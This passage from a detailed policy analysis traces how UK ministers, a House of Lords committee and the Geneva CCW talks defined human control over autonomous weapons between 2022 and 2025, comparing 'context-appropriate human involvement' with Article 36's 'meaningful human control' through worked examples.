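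Minor wrote that Article 36 would consider the elements of the government's phrase "similar in content" to meaningful human control. The group was evidently willing to accept the government's wording if the government defined it this way. None of the seven statements forbids parameters or requires a person to approve each shot, so the hypersonic missile example is not an argument against them.

### What ministers answered in 2022 and 2023

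Peers and MPs put some of these questions and others to the government, starting with whether the old promise still held. In a reply from before September 2022, published on Parallel Parliament, the MoD said its position on fully autonomous weapons was "clear and unchanged". The meaning of "fully autonomous" had probably changed, however. The MoD added that it would always ensure meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement "when deploying autonomous weapon systems". It now allowed that British forces might deploy some autonomous weapons, while still ruling out fully autonomous ones.

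On 21 July 2022 the Bishop of Oxford, who sits in the Lords, asked when human supervision would be a constraint, and whether the government could give an assurance that a person would be supervising the weapon at the moment of any decision to kill. In her answer of 4 August, which UK Parliament records, Goldie repeated that involvement could take the form of supervision or of operational parameters, and her only answer to the first part was the hypersonic example she had used before. She did not give the assurance, and her reasoning implies that she could not, because a weapon that relies on parameters need not have a supervisor when it strikes. The example also did not suit a question about killing people, since a gun that shoots down a missile is not aimed at a person.

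The bishop also asked what assessment the government had made of the ethical problems of using autonomous weapons against humans, which the ICRC had raised. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about autonomous weapons* (2022) prints Goldie's reply. She said that the government was "very aware" of concerns about the misuse of AI, and proposed that states compile examples of good practice for each stage of a weapon's life, but she did not describe any assessment. She also referred to "meaningful and context-appropriate levels of human control", using the word "control" months after Annex C had replaced it.

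His remaining question was whether the UK would support a treaty banning the weapons that the MoD had just called unacceptable, and regulating others to ensure meaningful human control. This time the government gave a clear no. Goldie's reasons, as recorded on Parallel Parliament, were that IHL already provided a robust framework and that, without agreed definitions, a treaty "would have to ban undefined systems", which would be hard to apply and could severely affect legitimate research.

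UNA-UK replied that negotiators would write the definitions, so the lack of them was a reason to start negotiating. Goldie's argument has another weakness, because the MoD had said that it opposed these weapons and that their use would break the law. To hold that position, it had to be able to recognise such a weapon. Either it could, and had the start of a definition to offer other states, or its own promise was as undefined as the treaty she objected to.

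UNA-UK also accused the government of inconsistency about innovation, because the government wanted a new law for uncrewed ships to stop regulatory hurdles from holding the industry back. This point is weaker, since a law that lets companies operate a new kind of ship may well encourage research, while a ban on a kind of weapon may not.

Lord Clement-Jones asked in September how the MoD would explain context-appropriate human involvement to officers who needed guidance on particular weapons and uses. Goldie replied on 20 September, in an answer published by UK Parliament, that officials were "exploring processes" that would include "further elaboration" of the concept. Three months after announcing the standard, the MoD was still working out what to tell the people who would have to apply it. Goldie also said legal reviews would help, because military lawyers at the MoD's doctrine centre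 conduct them and the results go into the instructions for using each weapon. The campaigners welcomed this as a description of procedure, but the public cannot read the reviews.

Goldie gave general answers to his other questions. According to UK Parliament, when he asked how the UK would deal with the global governance difficulties mentioned in Annex C, she listed the forums where it would work with partners, including the CCW and NATO. UNA-UK reports that when asked about oversight of military AI, she mentioned new "Accountable Officers" and said that the MoD was still developing its frameworks. In both replies she described institutions but did not say what a human must do when a weapon attacks.

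Towards the end of 2022, somebody asked whether users need to understand a weapon's effects "in each specific context" for its use to be acceptable, which was the question closest to Article 36's first requirement. The reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament, was that commanders and operators receive training to understand "the appropriate parameters of use" for their field and operating context. This is neither a yes nor a no, because the question was about a weapon's effects in a particular place and time. An officer may know from training that a munition is suitable for open country and unsuitable for cities, and still not know what it will hit in a particular valley on a particular afternoon.

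Goldie gave the most substantive answer on 15 November 2022, when asked about the ICRC's recommendation to rule out autonomous weapons that target humans, and about weapons that identify people by biometrics or by perceived gender, race or age. According to UK Parliament, she said that systems designed to identify targets on only these grounds were "very unlikely to comply" with IHL. This settles most of one item on Article 36's list, but it doesn't cover weapons that also use other criteria, such as one that looks for men of a certain age carrying rifles. She did not say whether the government agreed with the ICRC about targeting humans in general.

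The pattern continued in the Commons in 2023. An MP asked for an assessment of a resolution on autonomous weapons and human rights law that the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly had adopted on 27 January. In its reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament, the MoD restated the promise about fully autonomous weapons, said that existing law was appropriate to new weapons, and called the CCW the right forum, but did not discuss human rights law. Later that year, according to Forces News, another MP asked the defence minister James Cartlidge to agree that weapons should always be under "direct human control" and never operate autonomously. Cartlidge answered with the 2022 wording, that there must be context-appropriate human involvement. That wording allows control through parameters alone, so he implicitly declined to promise direct control.

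Ministers were therefore clear about the treaty and fairly clear about the most discriminatory kinds of targeting. They avoided saying whether someone must be supervising when a weapon kills, and whether its user must understand its likely effects in the particular place. The policy gives the need for speed as a reason for leaving the first question open. The MoD published no reason for leaving the second open, and it is hard to think of a military advantage in using a weapon without understanding its effects. Officials may have feared that answering yes would commit them to predicting those effects to an exacting standard, but no minister said so.

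### Two weapons under the two standards

An invented example shows how much depends on these unanswered questions. A frigate on the open sea, with no other ships or aircraft nearby, receives warning of an attack. The captain switches its missile defence system to automatic for ten minutes. In this mode, the system fires at anything approaching the ship at more than twice the speed of an airliner, and an officer can switch it off. Three missiles arrive within 20 seconds, and the system fires at all of them.

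Meanwhile an officer on land launches a loitering munition to search two square kilometres of a town for two hours. The munition looks for one model of army lorry and carries a single warhead. Pictures taken half an hour before launch showed three of these lorries in the area. The enemy is jamming radio signals, so nobody can watch the munition or call it back. After 90 minutes it finds a lorry of the right model and dives on it.

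| | Frigate's missile defence | Munition over the town |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adequate information | Yes: the crew know what it will fire at, and the surroundings are empty | No: nobody knows which lorry it will hit or who is nearby |
| Positive action to start the attack | Yes, when the captain switches it on | Yes, at launch |
| Accountability for the outcome | Yes, the captain | Yes, the officer, though a court might struggle to prove intent |
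| Context-appropriate human involvement | Yes, through supervision and parameters | Unclear: somebody has set parameters, but the MoD has not said how tight they must be |

The frigate passes every test, even though its system would be an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. Nothing the captain could learn between the first shot and the third would change the legal judgement, even though some lawyers would count the shots as three attacks. If the system stayed on for a week near a busy airport, the captain's information would be much worse, and the case for treating everything the system did as one attack would be much weaker.

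The town is a harder case because the officer's information is two hours old when the warhead explodes. By then the army may have left, and the lorry may belong to a builder who bought it second-hand. Or it may be a military lorry parked beside a queue of people. The usual worry about a machine moving from one attack to the next does not arise, because the munition can strike only once. The officer has set an area, a duration and a type of target, and could describe them all accurately to an inquiry. But the attack fails Article 36's standard because the officer has never made a judgement about this lorry in this street.

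The munition could arguably pass under the British wording, because it has operational parameters, which the MoD accepts as a form of control, and Burt told the Commons in 2013 that setting the parameters was "the human element". But the MoD's principles also require personnel to understand a system in its context and to have control in proportion to the risks, which are high in a town.

The MoD gave another indication when an MP asked what would prevent a sensor-fuzed munition from mistaking a civilian target for a military one. It replied, as recorded in Parallel Parliament, that "the targeting process, not the weapon" takes account of distinction, proportionality and precautions. If people have to make all those judgements beforehand, a conscientious targeting officer might well refuse to launch, because nobody can weigh the harm to bystanders without knowing where the strike will be.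 British forces could therefore reach the same decision as Article 36, but they would do so through the law and their own confidential rules. Two officers with only the published policy to go on could reasonably disagree.

Suppose the officer limits the mission to the 100-by-100-metre yard of a walled army depot, and to the ten minutes after a new image shows lorries inside and no civilians. The munition now searches one two-hundredth of the area for one-twelfth of the time. The officer still does not choose each lorry, but any lorry the munition finds is very likely to be a lawful target, and the effects of hitting it are foreseeable. Article 36 would probably accept this, and the MoD presumably would too.

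The limits become too loose somewhere between the depot and the town, and the MoD has not indicated where. Article 36's seven statements don't set a figure in metres or minutes either, but they would give the officer something to check. The case of the builder's lorry fails the statement about weapons that cannot distinguish civilian from military objects, and the use of a two-hour-old picture probably fails the one about timing. The government could have accepted both statements as policy in 2022 without signing a treaty or giving up the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement".

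## 2023 to 2024: the House of Lords inquiry and the government's reply

The MoD had never said how tight the limits on a weapon must be. In 2023 a House of Lords committee appointed to study AI in weapon systems had the chance to ask. Its chair was Lord Lisvane, a former clerk to the Commons defence committee. Its members included Lord Browne and Lord Clement-Jones, who had both pressed ministers on the subject in 2021, and Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former head of the armed forces. The committee questioned lawyers, computer scientists and campaigners before it questioned the MoD.

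### What the UK phrase leaves out

Noam Lubell, a law professor at the University of Essex, appeared on the first day and said that expressions like "context-appropriate human involvement" were "the correct phrases, but what does that mean?" He offered to list 20 contexts in which the appropriate involvement might differ (House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). For example, an analyst whose software picks out objects in images needs to do different things from a commander launching a swarm.

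Lubell did not think a treaty would help much. Its terms would be just as general, and somebody would still have to work out what they required in each case. He wanted governments to explain in detail how existing law applies. The MoD also thought existing law was enough, so it could have started writing that explanation without waiting for anyone else.

Taniel Yusef, who works with technology developers for the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee in June why campaigners preferred "meaningful human control". Yusef objected that the government's phrase did not specify the contexts, who would decide what was appropriate, how they would measure it, or how anyone could verify it. Yusef added that context can change in a split second, as when a fighter stops being a lawful target. These complaints are fair, but they also apply to the word "meaningful".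 The campaigners' phrase was clearer only because Article 36 and others had attached requirements to it.

Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations at the University of Southampton, thought the two phrases could work together. He told the same session that the government had made a good start and that its concept might "get some traction", although the work of explaining it had "yet to be done". In written evidence three months earlier, Enemark, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, had suggested five signs that human control is meaningful:

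- People control the critical functions of selecting and engaging targets.
- They can act in time to prevent or limit a mistake.
- They do not trust the AI too much.
- Others could fairly blame them for wrongdoing.
- The weapon's design keeps them in control, so that nobody can hand a critical function to the machine by flicking a switch.

Enemark agreed with the MoD that the right arrangement depends on context. Under what he called a "green-light" arrangement, the weapon cannot engage a target until a person approves. Under a "red-light" arrangement, it engages after a set time unless a person stops it. He thought a red-light arrangement might be enough against incoming missiles, or in places with few civilians. But he also thought that in some situations neither arrangement would make it acceptable for AI to select or engage targets. Article 36's 2013 standard was stricter, since it required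 a positive human action to start every attack.

But Enemark did not think operational parameters were always enough. His example was the Harpy, a loitering munition that dives onto enemy radars. It has a time limit and cannot leave a set area, but people might walk up to the radar after launch, and the operator may have no way to call the weapon off. He recommended that the government write a specific concept of meaningful human control into its defence AI policy. This would set a minimum standard for all uses, though how people met it would depend on the context.

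### Supervisors who get tired

Several witnesses doubted that a person watching a weapon really controls it. Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of artificial intelligence at Southampton, told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee in May that it was "irresponsible" to make people decide alongside machines that act in less than a second. He also worried about complacency, because drone pilots get tired and come to rely on the machine while the risks are low, so they are unprepared when danger suddenly arises. He was also concerned that machines may influence choices without people noticing, as shopping and film websites do with their suggestions.

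Laura Nolan, a software engineer who works with the campaign, said that people were "extremely poor supervisors of machine activity", especially when the machine was usually right. The week before, she had put a bug into her own code by making a change ChatGPT recommended, although she knew about this bias and was about to give evidence on it.

This is a problem for both standards. The MoD accepts real-time supervision as a form of control, but an operator who has watched a screen for six hours may not notice the one wrong target. The positive action that Article 36 wants would also achieve little if the operator simply approved whatever the computer proposed, as the group had told MPs in 2015. Nolan advised keeping people actively engaged in the task and using autonomy only where it brings a real advantage. For instance, it is better to attack an enemy tank column when it reaches a ravine,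 and a commander would want to choose that moment.

Jurriaan van Diggelen, who researches human-machine teams at a Dutch research organisation, suggested that people exercise control earlier, when they have time to think. Under what he called "prior control", a person works out beforehand what might happen and tells the machine what to do in each case. He said people already do this with one another when they plan as a team and then act separately.

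This was probably the best defence the committee heard of the MoD's view that setting parameters can be a form of control. However, van Diggelen said that the person giving the instructions must be able to anticipate how events might unfold and how the machine will respond, and that the machine must never make a moral decision that nobody has planned for. Few officers could meet those conditions for a weapon that would search a busy town for hours. Ramchurn added that the difficulty comes when the machine faces a situation it has not seen before. Van Diggelen's conditions for prior control are close to Article 36's requirement that people have adequate information about the attack.

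### Must the user know which target?

Lubell questioned that requirement. He imagined a loitering munition that attacks one type of radar and otherwise destroys itself. Its user doesn't know whether it will hit a radar, or which one, or when. But Lubell thought that if everything it can do is lawful, it is reliable even though it is unpredictable, and that reliability might be what matters.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 8 June that people assume the radar in such a case belongs to an anti-aircraft battery, when it could be on the roof of a hospital. The munition would have detected the right kind of object, but the attack would still be unlawful. Lubell's argument therefore works only if the user knows enough about the area to rule this out, and in a city that may require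 knowing about each radar.

Sharkey also gave an example that limits the argument from speed. He had no objection to the German MANTIS system shooting down mortar shells in flight. But he had read in the manufacturer's small print that it could also locate where a shell came from, and it would be a short step to fire back automatically. The mortar might be in the middle of a village. A person cannot react quickly enough to stop the shell, but usually has time to check what is around the mortar before firing back.

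Richard Moyes of Article 36, who appeared alongside Sharkey, said he would not ban missile defences. They select their own targets, but he thought armed forces used them "in an effectively controlled manner". When Lord Grocott asked him to name a weapon already in service that he would want to ban, Moyes was not sure that any existing weapon was plainly incapable of meaningful human control. He considered loitering munitions such as the HAROP borderline because they can search large areas for a long time. He wanted to prohibit weapons that keep learning what to target after activation, weapons whose duration and area of operation nobody can limit, and weapons that automatically target people. He said sentry guns on the Korean border could already target people automatically, though nobody used them that way.

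The Bishop of Coventry then read Moyes a statement by MoD witnesses that legal decisions about an attack need "a conscious, accountable human actor". Moyes replied that he did not feel "a million miles away from UK officials" in his concepts, but he differed from them over whether to turn those concepts into international rules. He thought that rules requiring users to understand a weapon and limit where and for how long it operates might merely help people comply with existing law. He thought a ban on targeting people would go further, as a precaution against a social harm.

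If Moyes was right about the officials, by then they disagreed with Article 36 mostly about the treaty rather than the test. Three months later, a minister described a much looser test.

### The MoD and the on switch

James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, gave evidence to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 7 September with Paul Lincoln, the MoD's second most senior civil servant, and Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes. Cartlidge used the Navy's Phalanx gun to explain context-appropriate human involvement. Somebody has to switch the gun on, based on a commanding officer's belief that the situation justifies using it. Cartlidge said this involvement made the gun lawful. If it "could just choose to come on and engage", he said, it would be a fully autonomous weapon.

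This test was clearer than any ministers had offered before, but almost any weapon would pass it, because a person usually switches the weapon on. Even a drone that someone launches in the morning to hunt for vehicles all day would pass. Cartlidge and Lincoln added that human involvement covers the whole lifecycle, and that people program Phalanx with strict parameters. Still, if switching a weapon on were enough, the promise not to build fully autonomous weapons would again exclude very little.

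Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked whether a weapon that complied with IHL would still be unacceptable if no human were involved. Cartlidge said Fairfax was describing a fully autonomous weapon. Fairfax replied, "Like Phalanx is once it is turned on." Cartlidge answered that Phalanx had only elements of autonomy because a human had been involved earlier. Lincoln said there would be no human accountability with a fully autonomous weapon. But the MoD also holds that humans are always accountable for what they do with a weapon, which would mean that no weapon activated by a person could count as fully autonomous.

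Cartlidge's other example was an anti-tank mine, which has "no direct human interaction" once soldiers have laid it. He thought its specific purpose helped make it lawful, and Lincoln added that British forces would put signs around the minefield. The minister was using a mine, though one meant for vehicles, to show how human involvement could work, whereas Article 36 had begun its campaign in 2012 by comparing armed robots with landmines as a warning.

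Fairfax ended by describing an attack on Britain by a swarm of perhaps 100,000 small drones, and asked whether it would be enough for a person to order the release of a defensive swarm that then decided for itself how to fight them. Cartlidge stressed that the case was hypothetical, but said that the defensive drones' parameters would be "drawn very tightly" and that the arrangement would then arguably be compatible with the policy, provided that the drones were not fully autonomous. Fairfax said that they would be fully autonomous after release. Lincoln referred again to the lifecycle and the design parameters, then discussed Patriot missiles in Ukraine.

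"Very tightly" is more than Alistair Burt had offered in 2013. Few people would object to drones shooting down other drones, but the officials' reasoning would apply equally to a swarm that one officer released against lorries. That swarm could make thousands of strikes without anyone considering any of them individually.

### What the committee recommended

In June, Houghton complained that witnesses kept adding complexity when the committee wanted to make progress. He asked them to agree that Britain should "proceed with caution" but never field a weapon whose behaviour people could not understand or predict, and should keep every weapon under meaningful human control. The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. According to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, the committee said the government must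 put its aspiration to be "ambitious, safe and responsible" into practice and win public confidence and democratic endorsement, particularly for autonomous weapons.

The committee found "context-appropriate" control difficult to define. It thought sufficient control depended on factors such as the operator's training, the system's transparency, and when, where and for how long people used the system. It recommended that the government integrate meaningful human control into every AI-enabled autonomous weapon it deploys, to make clear which humans are accountable. It also asked for consistent human control at all stages of a weapon's life, especially in selecting and attacking targets.

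These recommendations contain the campaigners' phrase but not the words "over individual attacks". The committee came close to Article 36's test when it specifically mentioned the selection of targets, but it did not ask for a new judgement for each attack. The government could therefore accept the recommendation without accepting Article 36's test.

The government published its reply on 21 February 2024, the date given in UK Parliament's *Government response to Proceed with Caution* (2024).

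| The committee's recommendation | The government's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Adopt definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons | Refused |
| Integrate meaningful human control into all AI-enabled autonomous weapons | Committed to it, "through context-appropriate human involvement" |
| Train users so that they can override the weapon where necessary | Agreed, but said that users need less technical knowledge than engineers |
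| Set thresholds for a new legal review when a weapon learns and changes | Said a new review would be appropriate after a "material" change, but set no threshold |
| Agree swiftly on an effective international instrument | Said existing law was effective, and preferred to continue in the CCW's expert group |

### "Meaningful human control" in the government's sense

In its reply, the UK Ministry of Defence said its phrase needed the words "context-appropriate" because defence has so many uses for AI. The purpose, the surroundings, the likely threats and the risks of the system's behaviour would all affect the type and timing of human involvement. A battle at sea or a high-speed air defence system might justify more autonomy than "a complex urban environment".

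That example indicates that the standard requires stricter control where civilians are present, as Enemark also wanted. This would count against launching a munition to search a town for two hours. But the MoD did not say how much stricter the control should be in a city, or whether a minimum applies everywhere.

The MoD defined "human involvement" as the many points in a system's lifecycle at which qualified people use their judgement to "influence, direct or limit" its behaviour and effects. Some of these people would work far from whoever deploys the weapon. Before use, people would write policy, test the system and train its operators. During use, they would follow targeting procedures, set parameters and monitor performance. Afterwards, they would report, investigate and update the system.

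This is the lifecycle approach that the UK had presented in Geneva in 2018, whereas Article 36's test concerns only the middle stage. The MoD listed what people might do at that stage but did not say which actions were compulsory or whether they were required for each attack.

The MoD also described its commitment in two ways. In one paragraph, it said it was committed to "ensuring" meaningful human control. In another, it said that meaningful human control "must always be considered across a system's full lifecycle", which is weaker because an official can consider it and still decide against it. The MoD probably intended the stronger version, since it added that it opposed weapons that would operate in any other way.

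A more important difference is that the MoD would let controls vary with the system and its use, but held that the requirement of "lawful and ethical effect is immutable". Control is then a means that people can adjust as long as the results are acceptable. Enemark had warned the committee about arguments that judge autonomous weapons by their outcomes, because such arguments rely on predictions and neglect the question of who makes the moral decision. For Article 36, the human decision is part of what makes an attack acceptable. A weapon that hit only lawful targets, without anybody having judged the attacks, could satisfy the MoD's fixed requirement but would fail the campaigners' standard.

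The government accepted the phrase "meaningful human control" but redefined the standard. Under its definition, a weapon meets the standard if people have been involved in a way that the MoD judges suitable for the context. Enemark had proposed that context determine how people met an independent minimum, but the MoD adopted the part about context without the minimum.

Two passages in the reply could have led to a stricter policy. The MoD agreed that users should have the training to override a weapon's decisions where necessary, which is hard to reconcile with weapons that nobody can contact after launch. It also said that its commitment to meaningful human control "derives from the UK's obligations under International Law". If the law already obliges states to keep such control, a treaty stating this would not impose a new duty on Britain. Moyes had made much the same argument in 2020.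 The government must therefore have had other reasons for resisting a treaty, and it gave some of them in its answer on definitions.

### Why the government refused a definition

The committee had proposed defining a fully autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force" without further input from its operator, and a partially autonomous weapon as one with some autonomy in functions like these. The MoD already had its own five-level scale, from "human operated" to "highly autonomous". UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* reproduces it from the 2022 Defence AI Strategy.

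In September, Cartlidge had told the committee that a very rigid definition "could have unintended consequences". He had also read out the American definition, which the UK had cited in a joint submission to the UN, and called it helpful. Lincoln said that a definition was not necessarily a bad thing, but that it mattered what people wanted to use it for. (He also said that US policy required "context-appropriate human involvement", which is the British phrase. The American directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment".)

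In its reply of February 2024, the MoD saw a "strong tendency" in the debate to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons. It did not accuse the committee of wanting such a treaty, but it called the prospect a "threat to UK Defence interests" and said it came at the worst possible time, given Russia's war in Ukraine and the growing hostility of other potential adversaries. It said these adversaries would use international pressure and legal instruments to hold back legitimate research while pursuing unsafe weapons themselves, and that Britain needed to keep its "freedom of action" to develop lawful defences.

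This is the reason the government gave. It did not mention the difficulty that Phalanx, a gun that shoots at missiles, would pose under a broad definition, although the committee's words "lethal force" might have left room to argue about whether Phalanx was covered.

The MoD had a good technical objection to the committee's definition. The word "can" made the definition depend on what a weapon is capable of, whatever limits its users impose. A weapon whose owners had locked its autonomous mode would still count as fully autonomous, and a ban based on the definition would cover it. However, the committee or the government could have fixed this by basing the definition on how people use a weapon instead of what it can do.

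The fear of a ban is harder to assess. Campaigners wanted a treaty and would certainly have quoted a British definition in support of it. But Moyes and Nolan had told the committee that they did not want to ban missile defences, and the ICRC's legal adviser, Georgia Hinds, had explained that her organisation started with a broad definition and proposed to prohibit only some of the weapons it covered. The United States had had an official definition since 2012, and this had not led to a ban. The UK had already used the American definition in a diplomatic paper, so adopting one at home would have added little to the risk.

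Lord Hamilton of Epsom had asked in June whether a treaty without Russia could work. Yusef said it could, because states make laws to set a standard even when they expect some governments to break them, and nobody can accuse a state of breaking a law that does not exist. Paddy Walker, a former army officer who studies autonomous weapons, pointed out that Russia decided the scope and pace of the talks in the CCW, and he doubted that this served British interests.

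Their answers are persuasive about weapons that the UK says it will never use, since it would lose nothing by giving them up. They are weaker about weapons that would be useful and arguably lawful, such as a munition that searches for artillery after the enemy has jammed its radio link. If Britain accepted a strict test for each attack and Russia did not, British forces might be at a disadvantage. The MoD's reply referred only to "defensive capabilities", the weapons that campaigners were least interested in restricting, and gave no example like this one.

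### Reactions outside and inside Parliament

Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) objected to the passages about adversaries, arguing that they showed Britain intended to be antagonistic and had no interest in dialogue with these states. This goes a little far, because the government also promised to stay active in the CCW's expert group, which includes Russia. But dialogue is unlikely to achieve much if one side assumes that the other will use any agreement against it.

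Drone Wars UK also questioned the MoD's claim to be consulting a "very wide range of experts", comparing it with the MoD's admission later in the reply that engaging with the public at large, for instance through consultations or polls, was not widespread practice in defence. The two statements are compatible, since the MoD could consult many experts without consulting the public. But the committee had specifically asked for public engagement, so the admission amounted to a refusal.

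The committee wanted the MoD's ethics panel to start considering autonomous weapons. The MoD replied that it believed this was already within the panel's terms of reference, which was also odd, because in 2022 it had recorded that the panel had no part in making policy on these weapons.

The Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024. Replying for the MoD, the Earl of Minto said the ministry would always have "context-appropriate human involvement and, therefore, meaningful human control" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024). The word "therefore" makes the government's position clearer than the February reply did. If context-appropriate involvement guarantees meaningful control, nobody needs to check separately whether the control is meaningful, whereas Article 36 had wanted "meaningful" to be a requirement that a weapon could fail.

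Minto also gave the government's firmest refusal of a treaty. According to Computer Weekly, he said the government had sincerely and deeply considered the committee's call for a swift international instrument, and had concluded that such an instrument would be "a gift to our adversaries". He thought the main safeguard was human involvement throughout a system's life, not a definition or a document.

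Members of the committee drew different lessons from their inquiry. Houghton described a sudden change of view. Parallel Parliament records him saying that the committee had come to see how "remarkably well regulated" lethal force already was, at least in the armed forces of more civilised societies. He also thought the technical evidence was so varied that it was hard not to fear having missed a decisive fact. His point about regulation supports the government's confidence in its own procedures, but it is a weak argument against a treaty, whose main purpose would be to bind the less scrupulous forces he had excluded.

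Clement-Jones wanted Britain to lead in creating new international law. He welcomed its support for the UN's first resolution on autonomous weapons the previous November. Such support had been Moyes's only recommendation to the committee. Parallel Parliament records him, Clement-Jones, as saying that the government had committed to human control at every stage of an autonomous weapon's lifecycle. He saw this as a gain, and it did allow peers to hold ministers to the word "control". Holmes argued in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report* that it was time to legislate on AI generally, and on autonomous weapons above all.

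### JSP 936

The government had promised more detail in a joint service publication, an internal rulebook that turns MoD policy into instructions for staff. The MoD told the committee in its February reply that the rulebook would appear in early 2024. It published JSP 936, *Dependable AI in Defence*, in November 2024, under a new government and more than two years after Baroness Goldie had said that officials would elaborate on the phrase.

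Lincoln had described the plan when the Bishop of Coventry asked how the MoD's ethical principles would work in practice. Developers would have to build the principles into their systems and carry out a hazard analysis of how each system used AI and whether its data might fail. The MoD would verify the results, and the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre would check for consistency across the department. In the February reply, the MoD added that the publication would set out who was accountable and how people should report.

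These arrangements answer some of the critics' questions. Yusef wanted to know who decides what is appropriate and how anyone verifies it. A directive that assigns responsibility and requires checks can settle both points, at least inside the MoD. It also gives the MoD something to measure projects against, so a team that had never considered how an operator would stop its weapon would have more trouble getting it into service.

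They are much less suited to the questions on Article 36's list. A hazard analysis of a munition is done long before anyone knows which town it will search or who will be in the street. The analysis can show that the munition sometimes misidentifies delivery vans as army lorries and that users must be told. It cannot replace a judgement about a particular attack, and neither Lincoln nor the February reply suggested that the publication would require a commander to make that judgement. Nor did either promise a rule on how large an area a weapon may search or how old the commander's information may be.

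A single publication for all military AI could hardly include such figures for every weapon. They belong more naturally in each weapon's instructions, which draw on the MoD's unpublished legal reviews. But the MoD could have publicly stated a general minimum, for example that nobody may launch a weapon unless they can foresee the effects of each strike it might make. Such a rule would have covered all 20 of Lubell's contexts.

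## 2023 to 2026: the wording of the draft international rules

In 2023 the CCW's members gave their expert group a new task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the group's Dutch chair presented a "rolling text" and revised it between sessions. Delegations had offered rival phrases for the human role since 2014 and now had to agree on one. Because the task required consensus, any delegation could block the result.

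### What the UK told the group

The *UK Intervention*, a 2023 statement on accountability, used three nouns for the human role. It said that defence organisations had to explain clearly how people exercise "control" over AI-enabled systems and what the limits of that control are. The level of human "involvement" would vary with the context and the system, but the ability to exercise human "judgement" over the outcomes was "essential". The MoD had made the same distinction between involvement and judgement in its ethical principles of 2022.

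The UK also co-sponsored draft articles on autonomous weapons that year with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States, and recommended the articles' accountability measures to the group. Minor wrote in 2024 that these states wanted to examine how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but opposed codifying standards in a new legal instrument.

The United Kingdom's *Characterization of LAWS*, another 2023 statement, discusses definitions, which British diplomats said "can have unintended consequences". They preferred to classify weapons by whether people could use them in compliance with international humanitarian law. Under that approach, the term chosen for the human role matters less, because whatever control the law requires is enough.

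The UK explained its own phrase most fully in its 2024 *Input to UN Secretary-General’s Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*. The government defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "operate without context appropriate human involvement or outside of human responsibility and accountability", and said that no state should develop or deploy them.

Readers of the 2022 policy could already infer the first half of this explanation. The second half adds very little, because the government also held that humans are always responsible for using a weapon. The substance is therefore in the first half, which depends on what the UK considers appropriate. This may be why the government was willing to explain the term in the same year that it refused to give the Lords committee a definition. A campaigner could not use the explanation to identify a weapon to ban without first asking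 the UK how much human involvement that weapon needed.

The submission's wording is also stricter than anything ministers had told Parliament. The government wrote that context-appropriate involvement "must result in meaningful human control", and that this control must be sufficient to satisfy its policies, its ethical principles and IHL. In April 2024 the Earl of Minto had treated meaningful control as a result of appropriate involvement. "Must result in" can instead mean that officials have to check whether the involvement produces meaningful control, and a weapon could fail that check. But they would check against British policy and existing law, neither of which contains a published rule about individual attacks.

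The government justified "context-appropriate" by the vast range of possible uses, much the same reason it had given the Lords. It also answered a criticism of its lifecycle approach, writing that it does not shift a commander's accountability on to developers. It said developers must give users a reliable system, and users must understand "through training" what effect to expect. In 2022, ministers had given Parliament a similar answer about training.

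The government wanted the Geneva group to adopt its wording. It asked the group to analyse how "context-appropriate human involvement, supporting meaningful human control" could work in practice for different uses.

### The draft's phrase, word by word

The group adopted the adjective "context-appropriate" but not the noun that came with it. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises an early version of the rolling text, which would have prohibited weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". By the time of the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, the chair had reversed the order of the nouns to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

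The phrase looks like a compromise. The UK had used "context-appropriate" since 2021, the United States and Israel had argued for "judgment" in the 2010s, and campaigners favoured "control". The chair may have combined the terms so that each camp would see some of its own wording in the draft.

| Phrase | Who used it | How much is enough | What people must supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "meaningful human control" over individual attacks | Article 36, from 2013 | The same minimum for every attack | Control |
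| "appropriate levels of human judgment" | United States, from 2012 | Varies | Judgement |
| "context-appropriate human involvement" | UK, from 2021 | Varies with the weapon and its use | Involvement |
| "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Geneva draft, December 2025 | Varies with the context | Judgement and control |

The draft's terms, judgement and control, are stronger than the UK's "involvement", because engineers and testers can provide involvement years before an attack. The draft also requires both, so a state cannot offer one in place of the other.

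The draft's adjective, "context-appropriate", is weaker than "meaningful" because it implies only that the amount of control should suit the situation, whereas "meaningful" implies a minimum that applies everywhere. Like the British phrase, the draft's phrase omits the words "over individual attacks". But the draft also listed measures for putting human judgement and control into practice.

The chair wrote a background paper on what the phrase meant. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that delegations were still debating the question that September.

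### Should context decide how much control is enough?

The chair asked whether people always need direct control over a weapon, or whether indirect control before it selects a target is sometimes enough. Human Rights Watch replied in May 2025 that absolute human control was unnecessary, but that the distinction between direct and indirect control was unclear. The background paper implied that a "kill switch" was direct and that limits set in advance were indirect, but a kill switch is useful only if the operator has time to press it.

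The group's main concern about limits set in advance was that they could be out of date by the time of an attack. It wanted people to exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before", because the facts that decide proportionality may change quickly. Read literally, "at the time of attack" would rule out many weapons that cannot be contacted after launch, including some that the ICRC would allow if their users could foresee every strike. "Not long before" could still allow some of them if the limits are narrow and set shortly before the attack.

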